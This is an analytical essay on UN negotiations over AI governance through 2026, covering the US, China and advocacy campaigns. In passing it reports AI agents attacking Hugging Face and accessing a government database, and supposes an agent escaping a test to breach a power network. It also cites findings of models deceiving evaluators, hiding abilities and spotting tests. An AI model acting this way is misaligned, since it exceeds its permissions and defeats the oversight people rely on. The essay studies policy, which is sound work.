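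EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, citing the UN press release "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade". Two Russian outlets report 42: the legal news agency RAPSI, in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), and Kommersant, in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The higher figure is more likely because it brings the number of delegations taking part to 183, in line with the 183 and 184 in two other votes that EconoTimes reports from the same release. Abstentions do not affect whether a draft passes.

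Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the 13-paragraph text, according to Kommersant. RAPSI reports that it confirms a central coordinating role for the UN and stresses technology transfer, digital sovereignty and the digital divide. It also calls for respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, agreed language from the American resolution of 2024. Like resolution 79/325, it leaves out military AI.

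None of the three news accounts mentions anything in the draft about catastrophic risk or loss of control. The closest point they report is a concern about technology being concentrated in a few companies and countries. Bengio also warned the Security Council about concentration of power, but the draft's supporters seem to have been thinking mostly about access.

Russia had tried to win over its critics. Before the vote, its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said other states had objected that the draft created parallel negotiations, quoted selectively from the Co-Chairs' Summary and focused too much on open-source technology, according to RAPSI. He said Russia had removed the most problematic passages. After the vote, he added that Russia had not intended to split the consensus on AI.

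The changes were not enough. The United States argued that the text favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft was an attempt to influence the review of the Compact before governments had seriously discussed it. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Norway also voted against the draft, two months after helping to lead the call for control of frontier AI. EconoTimes does not suggest that any of them objected because the draft neglected catastrophic risk.

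So governments can pass a text on AI governance without consensus, even over the objections of the United States and the EU, and in committee they needed the support of only 41% of UN members. Voting has also become normal in the Second Committee. In December 2015 it approved 18 drafts unanimously, according to tralac's *UN GA Second Committee unanimously approves 18 Resolutions* (2015). But in the batch that included the AI text, it voted on 12 of 13 drafts. In another batch that week it voted on nine of 12, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026).

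The full Assembly is due to consider the Russian draft in December 2026. All 193 members sit in both the committee and the Assembly, so the result will probably be similar to the committee's.

The advocates' governments could have put their own sentence to a vote in the same way, but none appears to have done so. They had reason to hold back, because a resolution on frontier AI passed over American objections could later be challenged for lacking consensus. Britain said after the November vote that the text did not have consensus, and delegations can say the same whenever someone tries to reuse its wording.

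Advocates might also have lost a vote. In the invented example, a vote helps because the middle delegation already accepts a sentence that names loss of control. At the UN, only 20 countries had signed the call for control of frontier models, while 79 voted for a text centred on development. Some of the countries in between might be open to a bargain. Zambia abstained in November because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue. Meeting that request would cost much less than providing a supercomputer.

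## The United States' changing position

A fourth explanation for the advocates' limited progress is that anything binding needed US consent, and neither the Biden nor the Trump administration was willing to give it. Most of the leading frontier developers are American, and an international rule would bind them only if the US government made it American law or the Security Council required the government to do so. Otherwise, OpenAI and Anthropic could ignore a UN vote that the advocates won.

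### Why a binding rule needs American consent

The United States can veto any Security Council order and decline to join a treaty. It may stay out of a treaty even when its president wants to join, because two thirds of the senators voting must approve. President Bill Clinton signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

Other countries could go ahead on their own, as 122 of them did in 2017 when they voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It took effect in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined, so it binds only countries that have no nuclear weapons. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would similarly bind countries such as Norway and Kenya, which aren't building frontier systems.

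An AI treaty might do somewhat better than the nuclear one, because AI companies want foreign customers. If the treaty's members included the EU and barred untested models from their markets, American developers would have a financial reason to comply. But the EU could impose such a ban without the UN, and the US government could retaliate with tariffs.

The General Assembly can adopt non-binding wording over American objections, so American opposition explains the lack of binding obligations much better than the lack of a sentence about catastrophic risk.

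### What the Biden administration wanted from resolution 78/265

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that told officials to "lead efforts to establish a strong international framework", according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024). The General Assembly's Resolution 78/265 was part of that effort. Officials said it mirrored the order, according to Defense One's *UN adopts resolution to keep AI 'safe, secure and trustworthy'* (2024). Roll Call (2024) traced the resolution to the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies in July 2023. In a statement carried by PBS, the administration said its goal was global support for "a baseline set of principles".

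The United States was therefore asking the rest of the world to endorse an approach it had already worked out at home. Delegations build on agreed language, so whoever writes the first resolution on a subject strongly influences later ones. American diplomats spent about three months and more than 40 hours of meetings on the text. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which came from Biden's order, reappeared the next year in resolution 79/325.

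They also kept much out of the resolution, which, according to the journal note, creates no rules, starts no treaty negotiations and proposes no form of international governance. Biden's order required developers of powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the US government. The resolution only encourages testing, so American companies had no duty to report to anyone but Washington.

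The UN General Assembly draft also protects national control in less obvious ways. It asks governments to promote safe AI while following their "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". It mentions technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so an American company can refuse a poor country's request for its technology. The draft excludes military AI. The United States had written its own non-binding declaration on that subject, and 54 countries had backed it by 2024.

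It is less clear why the Americans left catastrophic risk out of resolution 78/265. In November 2023, the United States and 27 other countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. When the Assembly adopted the resolution four months later, Vice President Kamala Harris said that governments must address everything from "catastrophic risks to all of humanity" to bias. So the administration did not object to the word "catastrophic." It may have judged that a text about development would attract more support, but it negotiated in private, so its reasons are hard to confirm.

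According to SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use*, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that AI posed "existential" challenges and gave the example of deepfakes that undermine political debate. She may have meant something milder by the word than the advocates did.

A month after the resolution passed, the administration stated its reservations more directly in a confidential paper for other governments. It wrote that it would be "premature" to call for new UN mechanisms before countries agreed on what existing UN agencies could not do. The United States wanted the UN to strengthen the bodies it already had. Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* reported on the paper in April 2024, just before talks resumed on the Global Digital Compact.

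The Biden administration lost part of that argument in September 2024, when it accepted the Global Digital Compact, with its commitments to create both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. But neither body would have any power over American companies, so the administration gave up little that mattered to it.

### From consensus to open rejection

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but American policy at the UN changed more slowly. On 26 August 2025 the United States chose to let the Assembly adopt the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote, although it was evidently prepared to stand alone. That same morning it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and, according to the UN summary, was the only country to vote against it.

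Four weeks later, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Klare reported. According to the United Nations summary of the debate, the United States also complained that "so-called 'existential risks'" were among the ideological fixations that endangered progress, though an American vice president had asked governments to take such risks seriously only 18 months earlier. That November, the United States also opposed two General Assembly resolutions on military AI.

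The Assembly still had to appoint the Panel's 40 members, and on 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday.

The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition this century. She objected to the UN's involvement even through a panel that could only publish reports.

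The vote had no practical effect, because all 40 experts took up their posts. But it showed that the United States could not stop the Assembly from doing something most members wanted, and that the administration would now oppose at the UN what it had let through six months before.

Kratsios repeated the rejection at the New Delhi AI summit eight days later. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports his argument that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control". He offered other countries what Washington called "real AI sovereignty", which meant building their own systems with American technology, according to New India Abroad (2026). Governments that worried about depending on American companies might have doubted that this would make them sovereign.

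The administration sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, to the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, which more than 60 ministers attended. Tanner and colleagues report that she spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and deploying the technology in ways that preserve liberty.

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, Borenstein (2026) reports that Trump also said the people warning that AI would "kill us all" were the same ones who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. Borenstein notes that the 2018 UN climate report Trump was referring to contained no such prediction.

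Kratsios was more measured at the Security Council the next day. He left room for international dialogue, though the NYU Center on International Cooperation quotes him warning that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two months later the United States, this time with the EU on its side, voted against the Russian draft in the Second Committee.

### The American case against UN governance

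Trump's remarks make the American position easy to dismiss, but there is a serious case for it, and some of it predates his return.

The first issue is sovereignty. An American regulator answers to Congress, the courts and, indirectly, voters, whereas UN delegates answer to 193 governments. Many of those governments are unelected, and most would bear none of the costs of slowing an American industry. Unlike the UN, the US government can also demand documents from a company in San Francisco or close its data centre. The Trump administration has used some of this power. It delayed the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026).

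Slowing AI could also do harm. If AI brought a cancer treatment two years sooner, and the treatment saved 100,000 lives a year, a rule that delayed it by those two years would lead to 200,000 deaths. A cautious regulator might overlook those deaths because nobody could identify the victims. Trump told the Assembly that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Kratsios had said in 2025 that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". Anyone who fears concentrated power, as Bengio does, could reasonably share that worry.

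Others distrusted UN bureaucracy before Trump's second term. In July 2024 CEPA, a Washington think tank, complained about the number of new bodies and programmes the UN's experts wanted, and said the plan "smells of a backroom UN power grab". The UN is also slow. Governments took six months to agree on the terms of one panel and one annual meeting, so a rule about a specific kind of model could be out of date before delegations finished writing it.

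The last part of the case concerns China. If American developers were eight months ahead of Chinese ones and both countries promised to pause for six months, Chinese developers could cut the lead to two months by secretly carrying on. A cautious American official would therefore want inspectors in Chinese data centres before agreeing, but no UN body has the right to send them.

American officials can also see which countries tend to win votes at the UN. China could draw on the kind of support it found for its capacity-building resolution to influence how the UN defines "safe" AI. China's 2023 rules for generative AI ban content that incites "subversion of state power" or undermines social stability. Few American officials of either party would want such a ban in an international standard.

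These arguments are strongest against a UN agency with powers over companies, which nobody was close to creating. They are weak objections to the Panel, which can't regulate anything, or to a sentence acknowledging that AI might cause a catastrophe. The sovereignty argument also doesn't address how American AI affects people who can't vote in American elections, such as Australians, whose government had a database accessed by an OpenAI agent. And if the aim is to limit China's influence, it made little sense to send a mid-level adviser to Geneva while China lobbied for the UN to take the lead.

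The two leading American companies weren't asking for this protection either. Altman asked the Council for common standards and for secure channels for governments and companies to share information about safety incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

### What Washington accepted outside the UN

Within days, Altman got a small part of what he asked for, but from Trump and Xi Jinping rather than the UN. During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting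 channel* reports that economic officials from both countries had discussed giving each other early warnings of potential threats before the summit.

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for a US military attack, and a quick call from Washington could persuade them otherwise. Both governments have reason to want such a channel, even if Trump thinks fears of extinction are a hoax.

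The agreement is narrow, however. The sentences the two governments published about the channel don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. The agreement doesn't require any developer to change a model, and it gives the other 191 UN members no right to see what the two countries tell each other. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs.

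The United States' preference for dealing with China directly on AI began under Biden and continued under Trump. When the two governments held talks on AI in 2024, American officials emphasised keeping communication about risk open, while Chinese officials wanted to work towards a global framework, according to Tech Policy Press. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Sandia National Laboratories paper *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on this agreement with official talks about military AI. It also noted that the two countries disagreed over the UN's role and over which values AI rules should reflect.

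At home, the Trump administration has accepted some testing as long as it is voluntary. Tanner and colleagues report that a government centre already had agreements to evaluate OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, and made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In June, Trump signed an order under which developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before releasing it. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences, which Bengio requested at the Security Council in September.

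On 12 September, Amodei called for independent evaluators to get complete access to the leading AI companies. Altman publicly supported him, Roytburg reports, but Trump answered that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president.

The voluntary arrangements give the advocates some of the testing they wanted. But companies can legally refuse access, and other governments, such as Kenya's, have no right to see what the American evaluators find. The administration evidently accepts that frontier AI needs some oversight, but it wants to supervise the companies itself, on terms they agree to.

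### China's support for the UN and its own developers

China's position at the UN has been much steadier. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said in July 2024 that China had put forward its capacity-building resolution because the AI gap between rich and poor countries was widening. He called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum", as Fortune (2024) reported. A few months later, a commentary in the state newspaper China Daily called for a global framework and standards, with the UN in the main role.

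China has its own good reasons to prefer the UN. It doesn't belong to the G7 or the OECD, where the United States and its allies wrote some of the first international principles on AI. At the UN it has a Security Council veto and many friendly governments in the General Assembly. It also benefits from any contrast with Washington. In September 2026 Fu warned the Council against "digital hegemony" and said AI should be a shared asset for all humanity, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

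But a country can support UN-centred governance without supporting limits on frontier AI. When China welcomed the Panel's members in February 2026, its delegate asked them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Fu also called for more open-source cooperation in September. Such cooperation would help countries that can't afford American models, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so a rule against releasing dangerous models would heavily affect them.

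Some evidence points the other way. Fu told the Council that technology companies should submit to public regulation and oversight. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said during his visit to Washington that AI must develop under human control. The Chinese government is also willing to regulate its own developers, since the 2023 rules already restrict what their models may produce. But those rules mostly protect the state, and a model could avoid every banned political topic and still help someone engineer a pandemic.

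China does not appear to have offered the UN any limit on the capabilities of Chinese models, or any right for foreigners to inspect Chinese developers. Like the United States, it did not join the Finnish and Norwegian call. France invited two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, to make statements at the September Council meeting, but neither was among the four experts who briefed the Council.

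As long as the United States refuses global governance, China can praise it without finding out what it would have to give up. If an American president offered a verified limit on both countries' companies, China would have to choose between its principle and its developers' freedom. Nobody has made that offer, so China's response is unknown. It might well accept, because the limit could stop the United States from pulling further ahead.

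### The shortfall before Trump's return

Trump's return to office cannot explain why the advocates had gained little agreed text by the end of 2024, when Biden was still president. Biden's administration had sponsored the first AI resolution and talked openly about catastrophic risk, but no UN text recognised that risk.

This objection refutes the simplest version of the explanation, that the advocates were doing well until Washington turned against them. It is weaker against the claim that nothing binding can pass without American consent, because Biden's officials also refused to give the UN authority over American companies. They refused more politely and were willing to sponsor principles, but the advocates were no closer in 2024 than they are now to getting an international body with powers.

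The absence of a sentence about catastrophic risk is harder to blame on the United States. Biden's diplomats led the drafting of resolution 78/265 and could have proposed one. The United States shares the responsibility if they didn't, though any other delegation could have proposed it too, but if they did and others refused, those delegations were the obstacle. Resolution 79/325 was negotiated entirely during Trump's second term, and negotiators may have avoided the subject to keep the Americans from calling a vote. But the February 2026 vote suggests that the Assembly could have included such a sentence over American objections if enough members had wanted it.

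Trump's return to office deprived the advocates of a possible sponsor. In 2024 the United States persuaded more than 120 countries to put their names to a text on safe AI. Biden never used that influence to get a sentence on catastrophic risk adopted, but a later administration with the same views might have done so after the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026 Finland and Norway collected signatures instead, and persuaded 20 countries to sign.

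## Few backers and unsettled science

A fifth explanation for the advocates' poor results is that few governments pressed the case on catastrophic risk before 2026, and scientists disagreed about how likely it was. Even with American support, a sentence on the subject would have needed a government to propose it and other governments to believe it.

The shortage of backers and the unsettled science made each other worse. A foreign minister who hears that experts disagree about frontier AI risk has little reason to use up a favour on it. As long as no government makes it a priority, nobody at the UN has much reason to ask scientists for an official answer.

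### The governments that pressed the case before 2026

Britain came closest to treating catastrophic risk as a UN priority. It convened a Security Council meeting on AI in 2023 and warned about superintelligence in 2025. South Korea gave Bengio a chance to speak, and the United States raised existential challenges before Trump returned to office. But none of these governments appears to have proposed a sentence on catastrophic risk for a General Assembly text.

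This is odd, because 28 countries had backed a warning of catastrophic harm in the Bletchley Declaration a few months before the UN began negotiating the Global Digital Compact. If even half of them had asked for the same warning in the Compact, the two ambassadors drafting it would have found the request hard to ignore.

One innocent explanation is that Bletchley was mostly a meeting for technology ministers and their officials, while missions in New York negotiated the Compact. A diplomat there may never have read the Bletchley declaration. Another is that a government can sign its host's text at a summit without caring much about it, in which case the 28 signatures showed less support than they seemed to.

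### Where the campaigners put their effort

Few organisations that specialise in frontier risk seem to have worked steadily on the UN's drafts. The Geneva-based Simon Institute did. In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, sent comments on the first full draft of resolution 79/325. The published comments, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed reports every six months from the Scientific Panel's working groups, extra reports on urgent topics, and an annual report timed for the Global Dialogue.

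Digital rights groups were better organised. They sent their views to the first Global Dialogue as coalitions, and five of those coalitions then published a joint account of the meeting. The frontier-risk organisations had money and famous scientists, but no comparable coalitions in Geneva.

Frontier AI risk advocates had a voice on the Advisory Body in Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype and later co-founded the Future of Life Institute. His presence may have helped get the statement that nobody fully controls AI into the final report. But he was one of roughly 40 members, the others had their own concerns, and governments were free to ignore the whole body.

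Many campaigners worked mainly in national capitals. In 2024 several groups spent months on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, one week after UN members adopted the Compact. The Future of Life Institute supported the bill and had earlier lobbied for the EU's AI law to cover general-purpose models.

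Advocates' choice to focus on binding law rather than UN texts was understandable. An organisation with one good lawyer could assign her to help draft either a duty that OpenAI would have to obey or a UN sentence that would not bind it. The duty was worth much more, even if it was less likely to pass.

The AI summits also appealed to campaigners because the host chose the guests. Campaigners could get a worried scientist into a room with ministers and company executives without needing the agreement of 193 delegations. But most of those countries were not represented at the summits. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called the summits and similar venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and described a UN platform as one promising way to hold such discussions continuously.

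### Whether they lost or hardly tried

All this suggests that the advocates hardly tried to influence the UN, rather than that they tried and lost. The best evidence is the timing of their largest campaign. The General Assembly settled the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025, after six months of drafting. The red lines campaign began 27 days later, on 22 September, when it was too late to influence the text.

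The campaign's press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), described an unprecedented range of signatories that extended to economics, human rights and diplomacy. These signatories might have been useful in the spring of 2025, when delegations were still proposing changes, but by September there was no draft to change. The campaigners instead asked governments to reach an international agreement within about 15 months. Transformer reported at the time that they faced "an uphill battle turning words into action". With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have reached no such agreement.

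If this reading is right, the other explanations are partly untested. Nobody can know whether the Group of 77 would have rejected a sentence on loss of control, or accepted it in exchange for help with capacity-building, if no government ever proposed one.

But that reading is unfair in two ways. Campaigners cannot table a UN text themselves. They can only persuade a government to do it, and some may have asked in private and been refused. Their lack of effort may also have been a sensible response to poor odds. In April 2024 the Biden administration told other governments in a paper that new UN mechanisms would be premature. A campaigner who heard about it had a good reason to lobby California's legislature that summer instead. In that case the low effort was partly a result of American policy, not an entirely separate cause.

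Frontier AI risk advocates therefore seem to have hardly tried to influence the negotiated texts, with exceptions such as the Simon Institute, though Bengio and others worked hard to gain access and succeeded.

### The call of 21 September 2026

Finland and Norway made a more serious attempt a year later, and they started by recruiting governments. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). Carney had his own proposal for a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints.

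This was much faster than a UN negotiation. But a prime minister who recruits by text message will mostly recruit people he already knows, and Zeff and colleagues described the result as a push by "a club of Western presidents and prime ministers".

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a two-page document, the leaders called on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. They asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution.

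The request for "mandatory" testing is weaker than it sounds, because the leaders addressed it to the companies and did not promise to pass any laws themselves. A company could make a test mandatory for its own staff and drop the rule a few months later.

The leaders also avoided the advocates' strongest language. They wrote of "serious risks to safety and security" and insisted that AI stay under human direction, oversight and control, but they did not use the terms "catastrophic" or "loss of control". These were the governments most sympathetic to the advocates, and they wrote the text with no opponents present, two months after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Since even they preferred milder words, it is not surprising that 193 governments had never agreed on stronger ones.

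The table sorts the countries on the official list that the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September 2026.

| Region | Countries whose leaders or ministers signed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain | 11 |
| Middle East and Türkiye | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 3 |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa | 2 |
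| Central and South-East Asia | Kazakhstan, Singapore | 2 |
| North America | Canada | 1 |
| Oceania | Australia | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None | 0 |

The list has 22 names because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The Finnish announcement, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), likewise counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. The Dutch government also released the call a day later, and Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The call was open to new signatories, so another country may have joined by then.

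Seven of the 20 countries are in Africa, Asia or the Middle East, if Türkiye counts, so "Western club" is a little harsh. But only five of the signatories belong to the Group of 77 (Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates), and three of those are high-income countries. The 20 countries together have about 6% of the world's population.

The countries that did not sign mattered more. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The list included no permanent member of the Security Council and none of the four countries that had hosted the main AI summits. According to the Panel's preliminary report, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese ones produced 35, compared with 13 in the rest of the world, so 88% of those models came from two countries that did not sign.

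President Trump denounced global control of AI at the General Assembly the next day, so the American absence is unsurprising. China's absence is harder to explain, because the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China was not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, and the call proposed something close to that. Beijing may have disliked the idea of verification, may not have wanted to join a text written largely by American allies, or may not have been asked. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had his own plan to broker a global agreement during the country's G20 presidency in 2027.

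Guterres welcomed the call, according to the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm. Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, later said that the UN's AI safety summit in Barbados had heeded it, as Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported. However, Ranne's ministry summarised the summit's main message as human-centred, well-governed AI with more evenly shared benefits, a general development goal that is not specific to frontier risk. Some governments also kept working outside the UN, and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) followed on 10 November.

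### What a negotiator can cite

When a diplomat proposes a sentence on loss of control, other delegations will ask for its source. If she cites an open letter, they can reply that campaigners wrote it. The best source is previously agreed language. The next best is a finding from a scientific body that governments created, because a delegation that rejects the finding has to explain why it helped set up the body.

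The Panel reported that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Their diplomats therefore cannot check claims about frontier AI risk themselves and have to decide whom to trust, which is much easier if the scientists agree.

Governments can disagree over how to acknowledge even a strong scientific report. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments had created 30 years earlier, published a report on 1.5 degrees of global warming. At the UN climate conference that December, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only "note" it. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion" rather than the report itself. The first report of a new AI panel would probably not be received any better than one from an established climate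 panel.

Governments sometimes act before the science is settled, though. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that industrial chemicals caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They had a plausible theory and an alarming observation, but they also had a short list of chemicals to restrict, and the largest producers were beginning to develop substitutes. Frontier AI has no substitute that offers the same benefits without the risk, so governments are likely to want better evidence before they restrict it.

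The evidence might arrive too late to be useful. The Panel called this an "evidence dilemma", a phrase the International AI Safety Report also uses. If the only convincing proof that people can lose control of an AI system is an actual loss of control, governments that wait for proof will act too late to prevent it.

### The Advisory Body's poll of 2024

Before the Panel existed, the UN's most direct evidence of expert opinion was a poll for the Advisory Body in May 2024. The pollsters asked 348 AI experts in 68 countries how concerned they were that various harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months.

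The largest share, 78%, were concerned or very concerned about damage to the reliability of information. States' use of AI in armed conflict came next at 75%, followed by inequality, including the concentration of wealth and power, at 74%. Malicious use by people outside governments, which could include an engineered pandemic, concerned 72%. Loss of human control over autonomous systems ranked lower.

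These results are weak evidence about the size of the risk, though a delegate who thought the advocates were exaggerating could use them. The experts came largely from the invitation lists of the Advisory Body and the UN's technology office, so they were not a random sample of the field. They also rated how concerned they were, not how likely each harm was. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of losing control of AI by 2040 might be terrified and still report little concern about the next 18 months.

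Those 18 months ended in November 2025, so the poll is now historical, but it helps explain why the Advisory Body's list of risks was so broad. The experts its members consulted in 2024 worried about many things, and the advocates' main concern was not near the top.

### What the two scientific reports found

Two international reports in 2026 gave negotiators better material. Yoshua Bengio led both, so one is not fully independent confirmation of the other.

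More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, which came out in February. Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They also warned that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so evaluators could miss dangerous abilities. They recorded wide disagreement among experts about the likelihood of losing control, which some find implausible, others think likely, and a third group thinks unlikely but severe enough to take seriously.

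The Panel's 40 members were blunter in their preliminary report in July, writing that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI "are lacking" and that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". They reported growing evidence that some agents already do. They also wrote that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give systems more freedom to act, and that existing oversight cannot adequately manage that risk. One reason is that a model might hide its abilities or intentions from its testers.

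These findings are compatible with February's, because the two groups of scientists were mostly describing different parts of the problem. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control, while the Panel emphasised that nobody had worked out how to control systems that were. But diplomats who oppose a sentence on loss of control will quote Bengio and colleagues, and those who support it will quote the Panel.

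The Panel was firmest about behavior already observed, such as models deceiving evaluators, and about the lack of reliable safeguards. It was more cautious about how severe the harm could be. It wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but "may" could mean one chance in two or one in a million. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reserves "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%, whereas the AI Panel gave no probability for loss of control.

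The wording also varies within the report. In the executive summary, the methods for retaining control "are lacking", but in a later chapter they "remain underdeveloped". A delegation that wanted weaker language could use the second version and truthfully cite the Panel.

The Panel's job includes recording scientific disagreement, and it did this well for economics, where it reported forecasts of AI's effect on growth that span an order of magnitude. It reported less of the disagreement about loss of control. It noted that only "some forecasters" expect AI that writes AI code to speed up progress. But Yann LeCun told the Security Council in 2024 that there is no evidence of an existential risk from current systems, and the Panel's findings do not set out that view. A hostile delegate could call the findings one-sided. The Panel might have strengthened its case by describing the objection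 and, if most members rejected it, explaining why.

The Panel admitted uncertainty about misuse, the other main route to catastrophe. It listed the use of AI by terrorists or other private groups to make chemical and biological weapons among the areas where it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Studies showed that AI was lowering the expertise needed to develop bioengineered agents, but the size of the risk was unclear. This was awkward for the advocates because a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons is probably the red line that governments would most readily accept.

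According to its disclaimer, the report has the members' "broad consensus", but nobody has to endorse every point, and their agreement is "broad, but not unilateral" (presumably meaning "not unanimous"). Readers can't tell whether 39 members or 25 supported the sentences on loss of control. However, the members included scientists from the United States, China, Russia, India and Nigeria, so it would be hard to dismiss the whole report as a Western product.

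The members also came close to giving advice, which their mandate forbids. They called AI agents a change that "demands action", and wanted rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting to ensure that people "do not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, that would rule out much frontier development, but no government seems to have read it that way.

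At the launch, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said the Panel had given decision-makers a shared scientific language, according to UN News (2026). But the realities he described as "on the record" and "impossible to set aside" were unequal access to AI, displaced workers and communities that depend on systems built without them. Although the report contained plenty of support for both this agenda and that of frontier risk advocates, Gill emphasized the one that most member states already shared.

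In September the Panel published a brief on misaligned AI agents. It gave negotiators a UN scientific source on both laboratory tests and a real case, the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

### The dispute over the Panel's independence

A scientific finding is useful in a negotiation only if delegations trust the people who made it. In July 2026, Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objected that the Panel had not shown it was independent of industry or governments. The article argued that without that independence, the Panel is hard to distinguish from the many interest groups competing for influence over AI.

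The concern about industry is reasonable, since the members include Silvio Savarese, who has led AI research at Salesforce, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud. But excluding everyone with such a background would remove many of the people who understand frontier models best. The Panel reported that 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, so even a panel of only professors would depend on company data.

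But Tech Policy Press went too far in claiming that neither the report nor the documents on the Panel's organisation addressed either kind of independence. The General Assembly had set rules on conflicts of interest and shared employers. The members wrote in the report that they serve in a personal capacity, had full discretion over its content, and do not speak for any government or the UN. These rules and statements answer part of the criticism, but they don't show how the Panel handles disclosed conflicts, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the members had full discretion.

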